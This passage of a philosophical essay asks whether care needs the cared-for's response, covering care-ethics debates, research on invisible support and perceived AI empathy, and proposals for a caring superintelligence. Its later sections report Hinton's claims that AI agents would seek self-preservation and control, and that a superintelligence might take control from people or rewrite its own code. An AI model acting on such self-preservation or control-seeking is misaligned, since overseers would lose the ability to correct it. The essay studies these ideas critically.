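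Bennett argues that Tronto is not among those who think care requires the receiver's recognition. Tronto treats the four phases as an ideal that people rarely reach, and uses it to identify what has gone wrong. Care without the last phase is probably worse, but it is still care. Tronto also wrote in 2013 that the response may come from a thing, a plant or an environment, and that other people can judge the result when the receiver cannot.

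He is surely right, since nobody expects a river to recognize a clean-up as care. But Tronto still expects some response and someone to assess it. In the case of the secretly repaired water supply, the response would be that people stay healthy, and the superintelligence could judge that itself. All four phases could then take place without the residents knowing. Yet Tronto wanted the fourth phase because carers make mistakes, and a carer who assesses her work alone is a poor check on her own mistakes.

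### Degrees of care

Bennett proposes instead that care comes in degrees. An action has to pass some threshold to count as caring. Above that is good care, and above that is optimal care, in which the carer has done everything she can and the outcome is as good as the circumstances allow. He prefers "optimal" to "ideal" to avoid suggesting that care has some perfect essence. He thinks the threshold is easier to find in a profession like nursing than in being a parent, and he leaves open whether and how to measure the degrees.

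Treating care as a matter of degree allows for the care that Noddings called "partly actualized". It also makes some conversations easier. If an old woman tells her son that she doesn't feel cared for, they can talk about what is going wrong without his first having to defend the claim that he cares.

Bennett does not say how much care loses when recognition is the only thing missing. The loss might be slight for the pharmacist's patient but nearly total for a lonely widower. If someone secretly improved the widower's heating, paid his bills and arranged for a cheerful postman to work on his street, he might still reasonably believe that nobody thought about him. The loss therefore depends on what the person needs.

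### Steyl on failed care

Steven Steyl's *Caring Actions* (2020) defines an action as caring if it aims to meet needs that must be met for the other person to flourish, even if it does not achieve what the carer intended. Steyl's thesis, *Towards an Aristotelian Theory of Care* (2019), makes an earlier version of the argument with more examples. A nurse who gives a patient his medication cares for him whether or not he recovers. In Karen Hesse's novel *Out of the Dust*, a girl with badly burned hands fumbles with a pitcher as she tries to give her burned mother some water. Steyl thinks she is caring for her mother even if her mother never gets a drink.

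Steyl also discusses a case from Collins. Two drivers each find an injured dog and set off for the nearest vet. One arrives in time and the dog recovers. The other gets caught in traffic and arrives five minutes too late. It seems odd to say that only the first driver cared for her dog, when the only difference was the traffic. Steyl concedes that Collins is making a slightly different point. Collins denies that the second driver's action has less moral value, while Noddings and Kittay are discussing when to use the word "care". Kittay could admire both drivers equally and still say that only the first had achieved care.

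Unlike the coma patient, the dog that dies gives no conscious or bodily response. If the second driver cared for it, then an act of caring needs no response at all. The case supports this conclusion for single acts, but less obviously for a caring relation that lasts for years and in which one party never responds.

Steyl wants consequences to count when we evaluate care, not when we decide whether something is care. He argues that if we say the woman who gave her plant vinegar by mistake did not care for it, we may forget to ask whether she was at fault. If she had been cooking with vinegar and left the glass beside the plant, a wiser carer would have smelled it first. But she may have had no reason to be suspicious. Kittay does not separate the two cases, though the difference matters to anyone who wants to do better next time.

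Bennett agrees with much of this but thinks Steyl has misread Noddings and Kittay. Steyl takes them to require that care meet needs, while Bennett thinks they require recognition. He points out that both expect carers to refuse some requests, such as immoral ones, without ceasing to care. He also worries that any talk of "successful" care will lead back to a yes-or-no view.

Each of them is partly right. Noddings' definition does concern recognition, but in 2002 she also asked for "some sort of positive result" for the cared-for, and the vinegar and the cure both concern results. Success can also be partial, since a patient can half recover. Steyl already allows for something like degrees, distinguishing mere caring relations, in which a carer acts to meet a real need, from good ones, in which she also acts as she should and for the right reasons, and from ideal ones, in which she also meets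 the need.

The views of Kittay, Bennett and Steyl would sort the main cases roughly like this:

| Case | Kittay | Bennett | Steyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coma patient's pneumonia clears | Care, because his body takes it up | Care | A caring action that succeeds |
| A plant gets vinegar | Not care | Probably not care, since good intentions mean nothing to a plant | A caring action that fails |
| A dog dies on the way to the vet | Not care, though the driver deserves praise | Probably care | A caring action that fails through bad luck |
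| A conscious patient recovers but never accepts the treatment as care | Not care | Care, though perhaps not good care | A caring action, and a good one only if the carer was right to go ahead |

Steyl's view is weakest in the last row. Because he assesses relations mainly from the carer's side, he has to count anything the cared-for does to frustrate the care as the carer's bad luck, which he admits is an awkward way to talk. A patient who knocks a spoon out of his nurse's hand may have a reason, unlike a traffic jam that delays her. Steyl does insist that even wise carers must consult the people they care for, who know things about their own needs that nobody else does. But this treats the patient as a source of information, whereas Kittay gives him a say in whether he has been cared for.

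Steyl also observes that a carer can meet some needs only if the receiver believes she cares. People who are grieving or want to share a triumph let down their guard only with those who they believe care about them. He adds that the carer need not actually care, since a good pretender could do as well. A carer nobody knew about could thus cure an infection or mend a pipe, but she could not comfort a widow as herself and would have to send somebody else.

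### Engster's objection and Darwall's standard

In *Does Care Need Completing?*, Engster (2026) attacks the argument from paternalism. He takes Kittay to mean that good care requires the receiver to endorse, explicitly or implicitly, the goods or benefits that the caregiver provides. If so, good care is non-paternalistic by definition. Engster argues that this definition neither reliably distinguishes good care from bad nor effectively protects people against paternalistic abuse.

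People sometimes endorse bad care and fail to endorse good care. Someone who has lived for years in a neglectful institution may expect so little that he is sincerely grateful for one bath a week, but his gratitude doesn't make the care good. A toddler may fight every attempt to brush his teeth and, once he has grown up with a healthy mouth, never think about it again. Kittay could say that he implicitly endorses the brushing by being glad of his teeth, but by that standard a carer could nearly always find some implicit endorsement.

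That is also why endorsement offers poor protection. The people most at risk are often those who cannot speak for themselves, and their carers are usually the ones who interpret their signs. Wilson notes that Kittay does not presume to know what it is like to be Sesha, and Peggy had the humility to watch Sesha's eyes. A carer without that humility could take silence for consent, and because she would be judging her own care, she would not think it had failed the test.

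Kittay's defenders could answer that she meant uptake to tell a carer where to direct her attention, not to be a test for inspectors to apply. The story about the leaf serves that purpose quite well. But then uptake describes a virtue of carers, which is closer to Slote's view than to the claim that actions without uptake are not yet care. Kittay has not accepted that change. In *Disability, dependency, and care*, an episode of the podcast Careful Thinking, she insisted again that receiving completes care. Her CV from January 2026 lists a forthcoming chapter, written with Lienne Harrington, that applies the idea to hospital nursing for people with cognitive disabilities.

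Engster's summary also differs from Kittay's own wording. Kittay says that people must take up another's actions *as care*, while Engster speaks of endorsing the benefits. The residents of the city with the repaired water supply endorse clean water every time they fill a glass, so on Engster's summary they might complete the care without knowing they had a carer. On Kittay's wording they have not completed it, because it never occurred to them that anyone was acting.

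Engster proposes replacing endorsement with an objective standard based on Stephen Darwall's theory of rational care. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), Darwall held that what is good for a person is what someone who cared for her ought to want for her, for her own sake. Her welfare doesn't depend on what she wants or approves of. The grateful man in the institution is getting bad care because anyone who cared about him would want him to have more than one bath a week.

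How good this standard is depends on how the carer comes to understand the other person. *'Care, Simpliciter' and the Varieties of Empathetic Concern*, an essay comparing Darwall's views with those of the philosopher Nicole Hassoun, describes two kinds of empathy that Darwall distinguished. In projective empathy, we put ourselves in the other's position and work out what to feel there. A visitor who thinks a mother is grieving too much for her dying child will find it hard to share her grief in this way. In proto-sympathetic empathy, we try to grasp what it is like to have the mother's feelings, without losing our own point of view. This second kind is closer to Noddings' engrossment.

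Darwall also separated care from respect. To care about someone is to want what is good for her, and to respect her is to recognize her authority over her own choices. By itself, his account of care could easily support paternalism. If a diabetic man keeps eating cake, anyone who cares about him will want him to stop, and wanting his good does not require them to leave the decision to him. This is presumably why Engster amends the standard to include the attentiveness, responsiveness and respect that care theorists have stressed. Under the amended standard, a carer who was right about the cake but snatched it away would still have given bad care.

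If Engster is right, neither the cared-for's endorsement nor his recognition of the carer is the standard of good care. The argument does not rule out bodily response as evidence of good care, since an objective standard would normally include whether the man is any healthier. It also does not show that carers may ignore people's responses, because a carer can hardly be responsive without them.

Kittay's view gives the patient the last word on whether he has been cared for, even if he uses it badly. He would lose that veto under Engster's view, where the answer depends on what a caring person ought to want and do, and in practice somebody has to judge what that is. When the carer is human, relatives, inspectors and courts can challenge her judgment. If the carer were a superintelligence that understood people's interests far better than they did, their challenges would usually be mistaken,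 and they would have little means of telling when they weren't. They would then depend mostly on the carer's respect for them, which Engster adds to Darwall's account. A superintelligence that hid from people it could easily have asked would seem to lack that respect, however well it looked after their health.

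## Experiments on help that goes unnoticed, goes unanswered or comes from a machine

Whether unnoticed help counts as care depends partly on how we define the word, and no experiment can settle a definition. If a man thrived for years on help he never knew about, Noddings could agree that he had thrived and still deny that he had been in a caring relation, because her definition requires him to recognize the care. But some of her reasons for this definition are claims about what happens to people. She thinks that the cared-for grows when he perceives the carer's attitude, that help without it nourishes him poorly, and that carers who get no response wear out. If these claims were false, there would be much less reason to adopt her definition.

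Psychologists have tested claims close to both, though usually with other theories in mind. They have also studied people who feel cared for by a machine that may not care about them.

### Support that a partner does not notice

In 2000 Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler published a study of couples in which one partner was preparing for the bar examination, the licensing test for American lawyers. In daily diaries, the examinee recorded whether they had received support, and their partner recorded whether they had given any. The two diaries did not always agree, so the researchers could identify days when the partner had given support that the examinee had not noticed.

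Examinees who reported emotional support from their partners tended to be more anxious and depressed. Support helped them most on days when the partner reported giving it but the examinee did not report getting any. Psychologists call this invisible support, and one explanation for why it works is that knowing about help has drawbacks. An examinee who sees his wife doing his share of the housework may feel that he owes her something, or that she doubts he can cope. If she pays the electricity bill without telling him, he has one less thing to worry about and no reason to think either.

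Practical help seems to be less of a problem than comfort. In *The costs and benefits of practical and emotional support on adjustment*, Shrout, Herman and Bolger (2006) used diaries from 68 law graduates and their partners in the month before the New York bar examination, and found that the practical help partners reported giving did the examinees some good. *The effects of daily support transactions during acute stress* reports a larger study of 312 graduates and their partners over five weeks. It starts from the general pattern in this research that receiving support goes with worse mood on a given day unless the recipient doesn't notice the support.

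Taken at face value, this is awkward for Noddings, since the examinee did not recognize the help that worked best. But it fits the response reading of her condition, since the partner might see the examinee getting calmer, much as the teacher could see the withdrawn boy filling his notebooks.

One reason for caution about this result is that partners choose when to help, and they probably offer most comfort on bad days. If an examinee does badly on a practice paper, his wife will comfort him and he will remember it, but he may still be miserable the next day because of the paper. The larger study partly addressed this by asking for the examinee's mood on waking and in the evening, so that the researchers could relate support on one day to mood that evening, the next morning and the next evening. That helps to establish the order of events, but something else could still have caused both the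 support and the mood, and only assigning support at random would rule that out.

It is also hard to be sure that the support was given. *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment* defines invisible support as the amount by which the support one partner reports giving exceeds the support the other reports receiving. That gap may often reflect real help, but a husband who wrongly believes he has been very supportive would produce the same gap as one whose help went unnoticed. The first husband may never have been engrossed in his wife, in Noddings' sense.

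*Testing the stress-buffering hypothesis of social support in couples*, a study of couples in which one partner has early-stage dementia, discusses how support for the caregiving partner might protect the patient's quality of life. One plausible explanation is that a well-supported caregiver gives help that the patient is not aware of. But a person with dementia may also be fully aware of help at breakfast and have forgotten it by the time somebody asks at noon. Noddings' definition does not specify how long recognition has to last.

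Noddings' best defence is that these researchers measured whether people noticed acts, while she was talking about an attitude. An examinee who is sure of his wife's love satisfies the recognition condition even if he has no idea that she paid the bill. A similar contrast has long puzzled psychologists who study social support. People who believe that support is available to them tend to do better, yet the acts of support they report receiving often don't help and sometimes do harm. We would expect this if knowing that somebody cares is good for people but watching her help can be uncomfortable.

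On this view, invisible support may work partly because the recipient already knows that someone cares about him. The diary studies cannot test this, because every examinee in them knew that he had a partner. They cover unnoticed acts within an acknowledged relationship, so they give no direct evidence about a carer whose existence is unknown to the people she looks after, like the superintelligence that secretly repairs a city's water supply. To study that case, researchers would have to give some people a secret benefactor, leave others without one, and compare how they fared.

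Such experiments would also have to run longer. The diaries measure mood in the weeks before an examination, but Noddings' cared-for is supposed to grow, which takes years. A student might be calmer on the nights when her father secretly corrects her essays, but be worse at writing them by the end of the course.

### Doctors who feel they get little back

The evidence on carers who wear out comes mostly from studies of burnout among doctors. Burnout has three parts in this research: emotional exhaustion, a negative and distant attitude to patients (depersonalization), and a low opinion of one's achievements at work.

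Bakker, Schaufeli and colleagues (2000), in *Patient demands, lack of reciprocity, and burnout*, followed 207 general practitioners for five years. They proposed that burnout develops in steps. Demanding patients leave the doctor feeling that he gives more than he gets, this feeling exhausts him, and he then comes to think badly of his patients and his own work. A statistical model of these steps fit the doctors' questionnaires from both the beginning and the end of the period. It still fit the later answers after the researchers controlled for each doctor's earlier scores, so the result is less likely to reflect only a permanent difference between cheerful and gloomy doctors.

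They also found that doctors who were more distant from their patients at the start reported more frequent and more intense demands from patients five years later, even allowing for how demanding their patients had been at first. Their proposed sequence hadn't included this link. The researchers suggest that doctors who withdraw to cope provoke the behaviour that exhausted them.

This fits Noddings' account fairly well. In her terms, a distant doctor is no longer engrossed, so the first clause of her definition fails as well as the second. His patients may sense that he isn't listening and press harder, which gives him even less reason to listen. Each side's contribution depends on the other's, as she claims it does in caring. But the doctors reported all the data themselves, and a doctor who has come to dislike his patients may remember them as more demanding than they were.

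In *Stability and change in burnout*, Schaufeli, Maassen, Bakker and colleagues surveyed 165 Dutch primary care doctors three times, at five-year intervals, and again linked demanding patients to burnout. In *When general practitioners don't feel appreciated by their patients*, Meier, Tschudi and colleagues (2015) studied what they call lack of reward in Switzerland, a doctor's perception that he invests more in his relationships with patients than he receives. They treated it as a risk to his well-being and home life.

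These researchers use "reciprocity" in a sense much closer to Claudia Card's than to Noddings'. Bakker and colleagues start from equity theory, which holds that people are distressed when what they put into a relationship is out of proportion to what they get out. Noddings expects no such proportion. Suppose a doctor treats a boy's asthma for ten years, watches him become a keen footballer, and is never thanked by him or his parents. For Noddings, the boy's football is a response. But on a questionnaire about give and take, the doctor might reasonably answer that he has given far more than he has received.

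Noddings remarks that bathing a delighted baby doesn't feel like a burden, which suggests that a small response can do a great deal for a carer. If equity were all that mattered, parents of young babies would be the most burnt-out carers of all, since they get almost nothing tangible back, though some of them are indeed exhausted. Some burnout researchers would readily accept the importance of small responses, because they think well-being depends heavily on esteem and approval as well as on balanced exchange. On that view, a single sincere word from a patient could outweigh many hours of work.

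The studies also don't cover the case that worries Noddings, in which the cared-for gives no sign that care has reached him. Bakker and colleagues' doctors suffered from patients who asked for too much, which is still a response of a sort, though an unwelcome one. A patient who silently takes his tablets and never comes back probably puts very little strain on the doctor. Their result supports the broad idea that relationships that seem one-sided wear carers down, but it doesn't test how silence affects them.

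The result is about carers who can tire, and even among them it would be risky to apply it to families without further evidence. A daughter looking after a father who no longer knows her cannot go home at six, which should make her position worse than the doctor's. But she remembers forty years in which he did respond, and that may sustain her in a way that a doctor's patients could not.

### The same words from a person and from a machine

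In the opposite case, people feel cared for, but it is doubtful whether anyone cares for them. Psychologists can create this situation quite easily with chatbots by showing people a sympathetic message and varying who or what they believe wrote it.

In 2024 Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with. Each person got a reply written by either a person or an AI, and the researchers labelled it as human or AI independently of who had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but people rated a reply lower if they thought an AI had written it. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), people felt equally heard by humans and by the AI when the labels were truthful. The effects of the AI's better wording and its unwelcome label had roughly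 cancelled out.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran a better-controlled and much larger test, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience and received a reply written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written it. Those people found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions. Those who privately suspected that the supposed human had used an AI found the replies less empathic. The effect of the human label held across reply lengths, delays and models.

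The label mattered more for some kinds of reply than for others. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care*, an account from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, to which one of the researchers belongs, describes how they prompted the AI in some of the studies to stress one of three things: understanding what the person felt, sharing the feeling, or being concerned and wanting to help. When the reply stressed understanding, people rated it almost the same whoever they thought had written it. When it stressed sharing or concern, they rated it higher if they thought a human had written it. People were less willing to believe that a machine felt with them or wanted anything for them than that it understood them. Sharing and concern are close to engrossment and motivational displacement, the two parts of Noddings' first clause.

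Dora Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the nine studies with a different AI model and 272 usable participants. The gap was, if anything, larger, at 0.47 standard deviations (between small and medium by the usual conventions) against 0.34 in the original. It was smallest for understanding. Both groups thought the replies were empathic, so the label weakened the message's effect but did not eliminate it.

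This is the best experimental support for Noddings' claim that perceiving a caring attitude does people good. In the diary studies, days when the examinee noticed support might have differed in many other ways from days when he didn't. Here only people's beliefs about the author differed, and those beliefs changed how they felt.

But it supports her claim about psychology better than it supports her definition. No human had written any of the replies, so the people who felt better were responding to an attitude that nobody had, and they had no caring relation in Noddings' sense. If the benefit comes from believing that someone cares, a good pretender can provide it too, as Steyl had already conceded. Anyone who thinks that the carer must really care needs a reason other than how the cared-for feels.

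Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants could choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a slower one from a human, and many chose to wait. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that 40 percent were willing to wait up to two years, though it is easier to choose a two-year wait in an online study than to sit through one. Some people chose to wait just so that a human would read what they had written, with no reply at all. They wanted somebody's attention even if nothing came of it, which is almost the reverse of the secretly repaired water supply, where people get all the benefits of attention without knowing that anyone is attending to them.

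### The results from 2026

Studies published in 2026 complicate this, mainly because they differ in what they asked people to do.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied relationships instead of single messages. Their 492 participants, students in Germany, spent 15 minutes online with a partner, exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions. When everyone believed the partner was human and the questions were personal, people felt closer to the AI than to real humans (4.48 against 3.85), apparently because the AI disclosed more about its invented life. Average closeness was 3.72 when the researchers labelled the partner as an AI and 4.17 when they labelled the partner as human. Participants also wrote about 8% less to a partner they thought was an AI.

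Closeness still grew by about one point when the partner was labelled an AI, even though all the partners' answers had been written beforehand and neither the AI nor the human partners read what participants wrote. People can therefore feel closer to a partner who is paying them no attention, so how close a person feels is poor evidence that the carer is engrossed. This gives Noddings reason to keep her first clause separate from her second.

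The main evidence against the idea that people rate help lower when they think it comes from an AI is *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026). Participants rated advice written for a friend facing a possible break-up. Humans wrote half of the advice and GPT-4 wrote the other half, and the researchers told readers that the author was human, that it was an AI, or nothing about the author. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label made no significant difference to any of the ratings. Participants rated the AI's advice higher for overall quality, and thought its author understood the friend better and was more motivated to help. In the second, with 500 participants and a more conspicuous label, readers who thought an AI had written the advice gave lower ratings for overall quality (3.60 against 3.91 out of 5) and for sharing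 the friend's feelings (3.08 against 3.41).

The researchers conclude that readers respond mainly to the wording and that evidence of a bias against AI was limited, but their results allow for more bias than this suggests. In the first experiment, the average under the AI label was lower than under the human label in all eight comparisons, though only slightly. They also set the significance threshold at 1% rather than the more usual 5%. At 5%, the label would have had a significant effect on all four ratings in the second experiment. Nearly a third of participants in the first experiment could not say afterwards what they had been told about the author. The researchers excluded them, but their number suggests that the label was easy to overlook.

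More importantly, the participants in these experiments judged advice to an imaginary friend, so nobody was being cared for. Rubin and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had just written about something that had upset them. People may well care more about whether sympathy is sincere when it is meant for them, and Festor and colleagues accept that results might differ for people in real need of empathy. Experiments with people's own troubles are therefore better evidence of how the cared-for receives care.

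In the four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) dropped the deception and told people which replies came from humans and which from an AI. They let people choose between them, then asked them to rate the reply they received on a seven-point scale.

| Study | Situations | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in feeling heard |
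|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (152 people) | Imagined | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89, on all ratings combined |
| 2 (196 people) | Imagined | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 (195 people) | Imagined, half of them happy | Highly rated online recruits and trained crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 (148 people) | From their own lives | Strangers recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

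People preferred a human, though not overwhelmingly, and about a quarter of those in the first and last studies chose the AI most of the time. Yet people agreed more strongly that the AI's replies comforted them, validated them and made them feel cared for than that the human replies did. This lead shrank considerably when the human replies came from better writers. The AI also had no reliable lead over good human replies in how authentic a reply felt or how connected people felt to whoever wrote it.

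People chose between a human and an AI before reading the replies, so the two sets of replies are not quite comparable. In the study of people's own lives, the AI answered only the troubles that people had chosen to give it. They may have saved the ones that mattered most for a human, and then expected more of the human's reply. The human writers were also strangers to the participants, which sets a low standard for human care. Noddings' carers are mostly parents, teachers and friends.

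Wenger and colleagues also asked people how much effort had gone into each reply. People who saw more effort tended to feel more heard, and they saw more effort in the AI's replies than in the humans'. Effort is a natural sign that someone has put her own concerns aside, so it is close to what Noddings thinks the cared-for perceives. But the AI had made no effort in any ordinary sense. The researchers suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were human, or may not have thought about how little effort the AI needs to reply.

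*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature. It reports that people rate AI's sympathetic messages above those written by humans, but rate a message lower when they think an AI wrote it. They also tend to want empathy from a human even when they rate the AI's more highly or have to wait for a person. This is a fair summary of the evidence at the end of 2026. The experiments used models such as PaLM 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so AI's advantage in wording may well be larger now. Better wording would not necessarily remove the penalty for messages people think an AI wrote, because that penalty depends on what readers think a machine is.

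*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) points out that learning an AI wrote a reply changes what the reader believes about its source but not the reply itself, and that this belief cannot tell us what the source was actually doing when it produced the reply. This limits every experiment of this kind. Rubin and colleagues can show that people feel less cared for when they think a machine is speaking to them, but not that the machine doesn't care. Even if all of Wenger and colleagues' participants had felt cared for by an AI, that would not be evidence that it cared.

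People can feel cared for by a machine without believing that it cares. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all the participants described a chatbot's empathy as a programmed simulation. Most thought it could not have the part of empathy that involves resonating with someone and caring about them, because this requires inner feelings. Some could still take comfort in the chatbot's empathy, knowing it was simulated.

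Noddings' second clause does not fit these people neatly. They feel something like the comfort of a baby in his mother's arms, but they also believe that nobody is there, which a baby cannot believe. If the machine has no caring attitude, they are right, and there is no care for them to receive. If a later machine did care about them and they still believed its care was simulated, they would feel cared for while denying that the care was real, so Noddings' condition would be at best half met. Judging by the label experiments, they would also lose some of the comfort, because the same kind words help people less when they think no one means them.

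## Proposals for a caring superintelligence, and what human response would give it

The chatbots in these experiments offered kind words, probably without caring about anyone. Several researchers want developers to build AI that does care, so that it still looks after people once it is far more capable than they are. They describe this carer in some detail but usually say less about what the people in its care would contribute.

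### What the proposals leave for people to do

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made today's AI possible, told a conference in Las Vegas that any smart AI agent would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. He said we know of only one case of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He wanted developers to give AI maternal instincts. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*). The magazine Entrepreneur reports that he didn't know how to build one.

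Hinton understates the baby's role in his comparison. The baby controls his mother by crying and smiling, which works only because what he does matters to her. He doesn't have to recognize that she cares for him. So the comparison relies on the baby's responses changing the carer's behaviour, not on his acknowledging her care.

In September 2026 Hinton seemed less confident that people would stay in control. He said that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when it had to, but added that "a lot of the time it just will take control away from us" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A mother who takes scissors from her baby does much the same, but if she overruled the baby whenever that was quickest, the baby would hardly be controlling her. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a news agency report from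 a science festival in Tenerife that October, describes the people in Hinton's comparison as a helpless baby.

The philosopher Michael Prinzing had earlier proposed, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, instructing an AI to love humanity. He argues that we should treat the problem as one about a relationship, and that love makes a personal relationship good. He would give an AI of roughly human ability the goal of loving everyone equally, and expects it to understand love better as it becomes more intelligent. He means the love between friends or relatives, and compassion for people in need. In the studies he cites, people found it contradictory to say that someone loved another person without being invested in that person's well-being for that person's own sake. This investment is close to the motivational displacement in Noddings' first clause.

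Prinzing asks almost nothing of the people whom the AI loves. He doesn't say that they would have to love it back, or even notice that it loved them. He thinks it would sometimes stand back and let them struggle, as a father might with his daughter. Anyone who wanted its help would have a reason not to be too hostile to others, because it would love those people too. If two enemies each insisted that it take sides, it would probably withdraw from both.

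Civic AI, a project at Oxford, gives people a larger role. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* sets out six principles, drawing on Joan Tronto's care ethics and the work of Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. One of them, responsiveness, corresponds to Tronto's phase of care-receiving and requires AI systems to change their behaviour in response to community feedback.

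Tang would prefer people to go on looking after one another, helped by many small AI systems that each belong to one place, like the local spirits that Shinto calls kami. Otherwise, Tang worries, AI will become a gardener and humanity its garden, tended by something thousands of times faster. Tang also thinks Hinton's comparison of AI to a parent fails, because parents and children live at similar speeds. The worry applies even if the gardener is devoted, because she can see that her roses are thriving but they can't tell her that they would rather not have been moved.

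Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, gives human response the largest role. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of "human enfeeblement", in which people hand so much work to AI that they forget how to run their own civilization. Rousse thinks people could also lose the ability to care about things. He treats this ability as a set of skills, including noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing without guarantees and keeping promises to others. People lose these skills if they don't use them, so he wants AI to give them occasions to practise. He calls this a move "from catering to caring".

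### Learning whether care has worked

Response helps a human carer in several ways, most obviously by showing her whether her care is working. A mother who feeds a crying baby learns whether he was hungry by seeing whether he stops crying. A superintelligence could often know this kind of thing without a response. It might detect an infection before the patient felt ill, and know that the drug had worked before he felt better.

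People's responses can also mislead a carer. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Gopnik points out that people are often bad at recognizing their own goals. She could finish her column on time only by turning off the internet. Social media algorithms use an enormous number of responses to hold the attention of people who would rather be doing something else. A superintelligence that really cared about Gopnik would presumably work out that she wanted to write.

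But people's objections can correct a carer who is wrong about what is good for them. Prinzing mentions a religious zealot who converts people by force and sincerely thinks she is advancing their well-being. She won't discover her mistake by measuring the results, since by her standards the converts are doing well. Their protests are the best evidence she has that she is wrong. Prinzing expects a superintelligence to understand well-being better than people do, and he may be right. But if it misunderstood what well-being is, knowing more facts might only make it better at imposing its mistaken view.

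Other people would also learn from these responses. Suppose a superintelligence ran a town's schools and parents kept complaining about them. The superintelligence might already know everything in the complaints, but the neighbours would not, and they would need their own evidence about whether to trust it.

Noddings thinks response is more than information. She says the carer meets the other person as a subject, not as a "data source". A doctor who asks how you are feeling only to fill in a box on a form gets the information but hasn't received you in Noddings' sense.

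### Rewarding and sustaining the carer

Response also keeps human carers going, and the findings on burnout among doctors give this some support. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) considers how AI systems' immunity to fatigue and probable lack of conscious experience affect the social roles they can fill, including caring ones. An AI without conscious experience could not enjoy a smile from the person it cared for, and one that never tired would not need the encouragement.

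It would probably be dangerous to build a superintelligence whose concern for people depended on a pleasant response. People are often ungrateful or silent, and it might lose interest in them or come to prefer those who responded well. One of the mothers Noddings discusses admitted that she enjoyed her more responsive baby more, and a superintelligence with the same tendency would fail Prinzing's requirement that it love everyone equally.

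Something else would then have to keep its care in place. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that Hinton questioned in October whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would survive the AI rewriting its own code. He had offered an answer the year before, when he said that most caring AI mothers would not want to get rid of the maternal instinct "because they don't want us to die", as Rogelberg reports. On this view, a carer would choose to keep its care. A parent offered a pill that would end her love for her children would normally refuse it, because she can see what would happen to them. This is plausible for a carer that already cares wholeheartedly, but we would still need to know how to make one.

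Response could still matter to a superintelligence that didn't need it. A father who never got tired would still want to see his daughter's face when she first rode a bicycle without help, because he wants her to be happy and seeing her happy satisfies that wish. If a superintelligence were engrossed in people, their delight and disappointment would matter to it in the same way. Indifference to how they responded would suggest that it wasn't engrossed in them. So a response could reward a superintelligence because it cares, without being the reason it goes on caring.

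Earp and colleagues also warn that unrealistic expectations formed with AI could carry over into relationships between people. A boy who grows up with a tireless machine that needs no thanks may be slow to notice that his mother needs some. So a superintelligence might do well to encourage people to respond to their human carers, even if it could itself do without a response.

### Making the relation

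In Noddings' definition, the cared-for's response is also part of what makes the relation a caring one. This is true whether or not the carer needs anything, so the response would still be necessary however capable the carer became.

Gopnik says that care "doesn't require even implicit negotiation or reciprocity", which seems to contradict Noddings, but she is rejecting the kind of bargain that contract theorists have in mind, and Noddings rejects that too. Her example is a father with a helpless infant, who extends his own interests to include the child's. Gopnik also thinks that parents have to turn a creature who can't make decisions into one who can, and who may go on to reject their goals. The child has to do a good deal for this to happen, but doesn't have to recognize the parents' care.

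Noddings describes how a young child helps to prepare a meal. At first he can do little more than hand his mother a spoon, poke the Jello to see whether it has set and pat the hamburgers flat. Later he can crack eggs without squashing them, and eventually he can cook whole dinners. His mother could do all of it faster without him. Noddings says that what matters most is whether the child is welcome and whether his mother sees him as a contributing person.

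A superintelligence would be in the mother's position with almost everything people did. It could cook the dinner, and probably write the symphony, without help, but it could not do these things together with people unless they took part. If a caring relation is something like cooking together, it would still need a human response, however capable the carer became. Anyone who agrees with Slote that caring is a quality of the carer will reply that the mother cares for the child just as much on evenings when he stays out of the kitchen. That seems true, though the two of them don't cook together on those evenings.

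There may also be a limit to how many relations of this kind one carer can have. Noddings quotes the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner on what a child needs in order to develop: "Somebody has got to be crazy about that kid!" She adds that a teacher can't be crazy about every child, because the idea loses its force when applied to so many. Prinzing thinks a superintelligence could avoid the problem, since he takes impartiality to be equal partiality towards everyone. A superintelligence might have enough attention for that. But part of what a child enjoys may be that his grandmother prefers him to other children, and a carer equally partial to eight billion people could not give him that.

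### Endorsing the care

In Kittay's account, the cared-for person's uptake also endorses the care, and no carer can give that endorsement for him. A surgeon may know much better than her patient whether he needs an operation, but her knowledge doesn't amount to his agreement.

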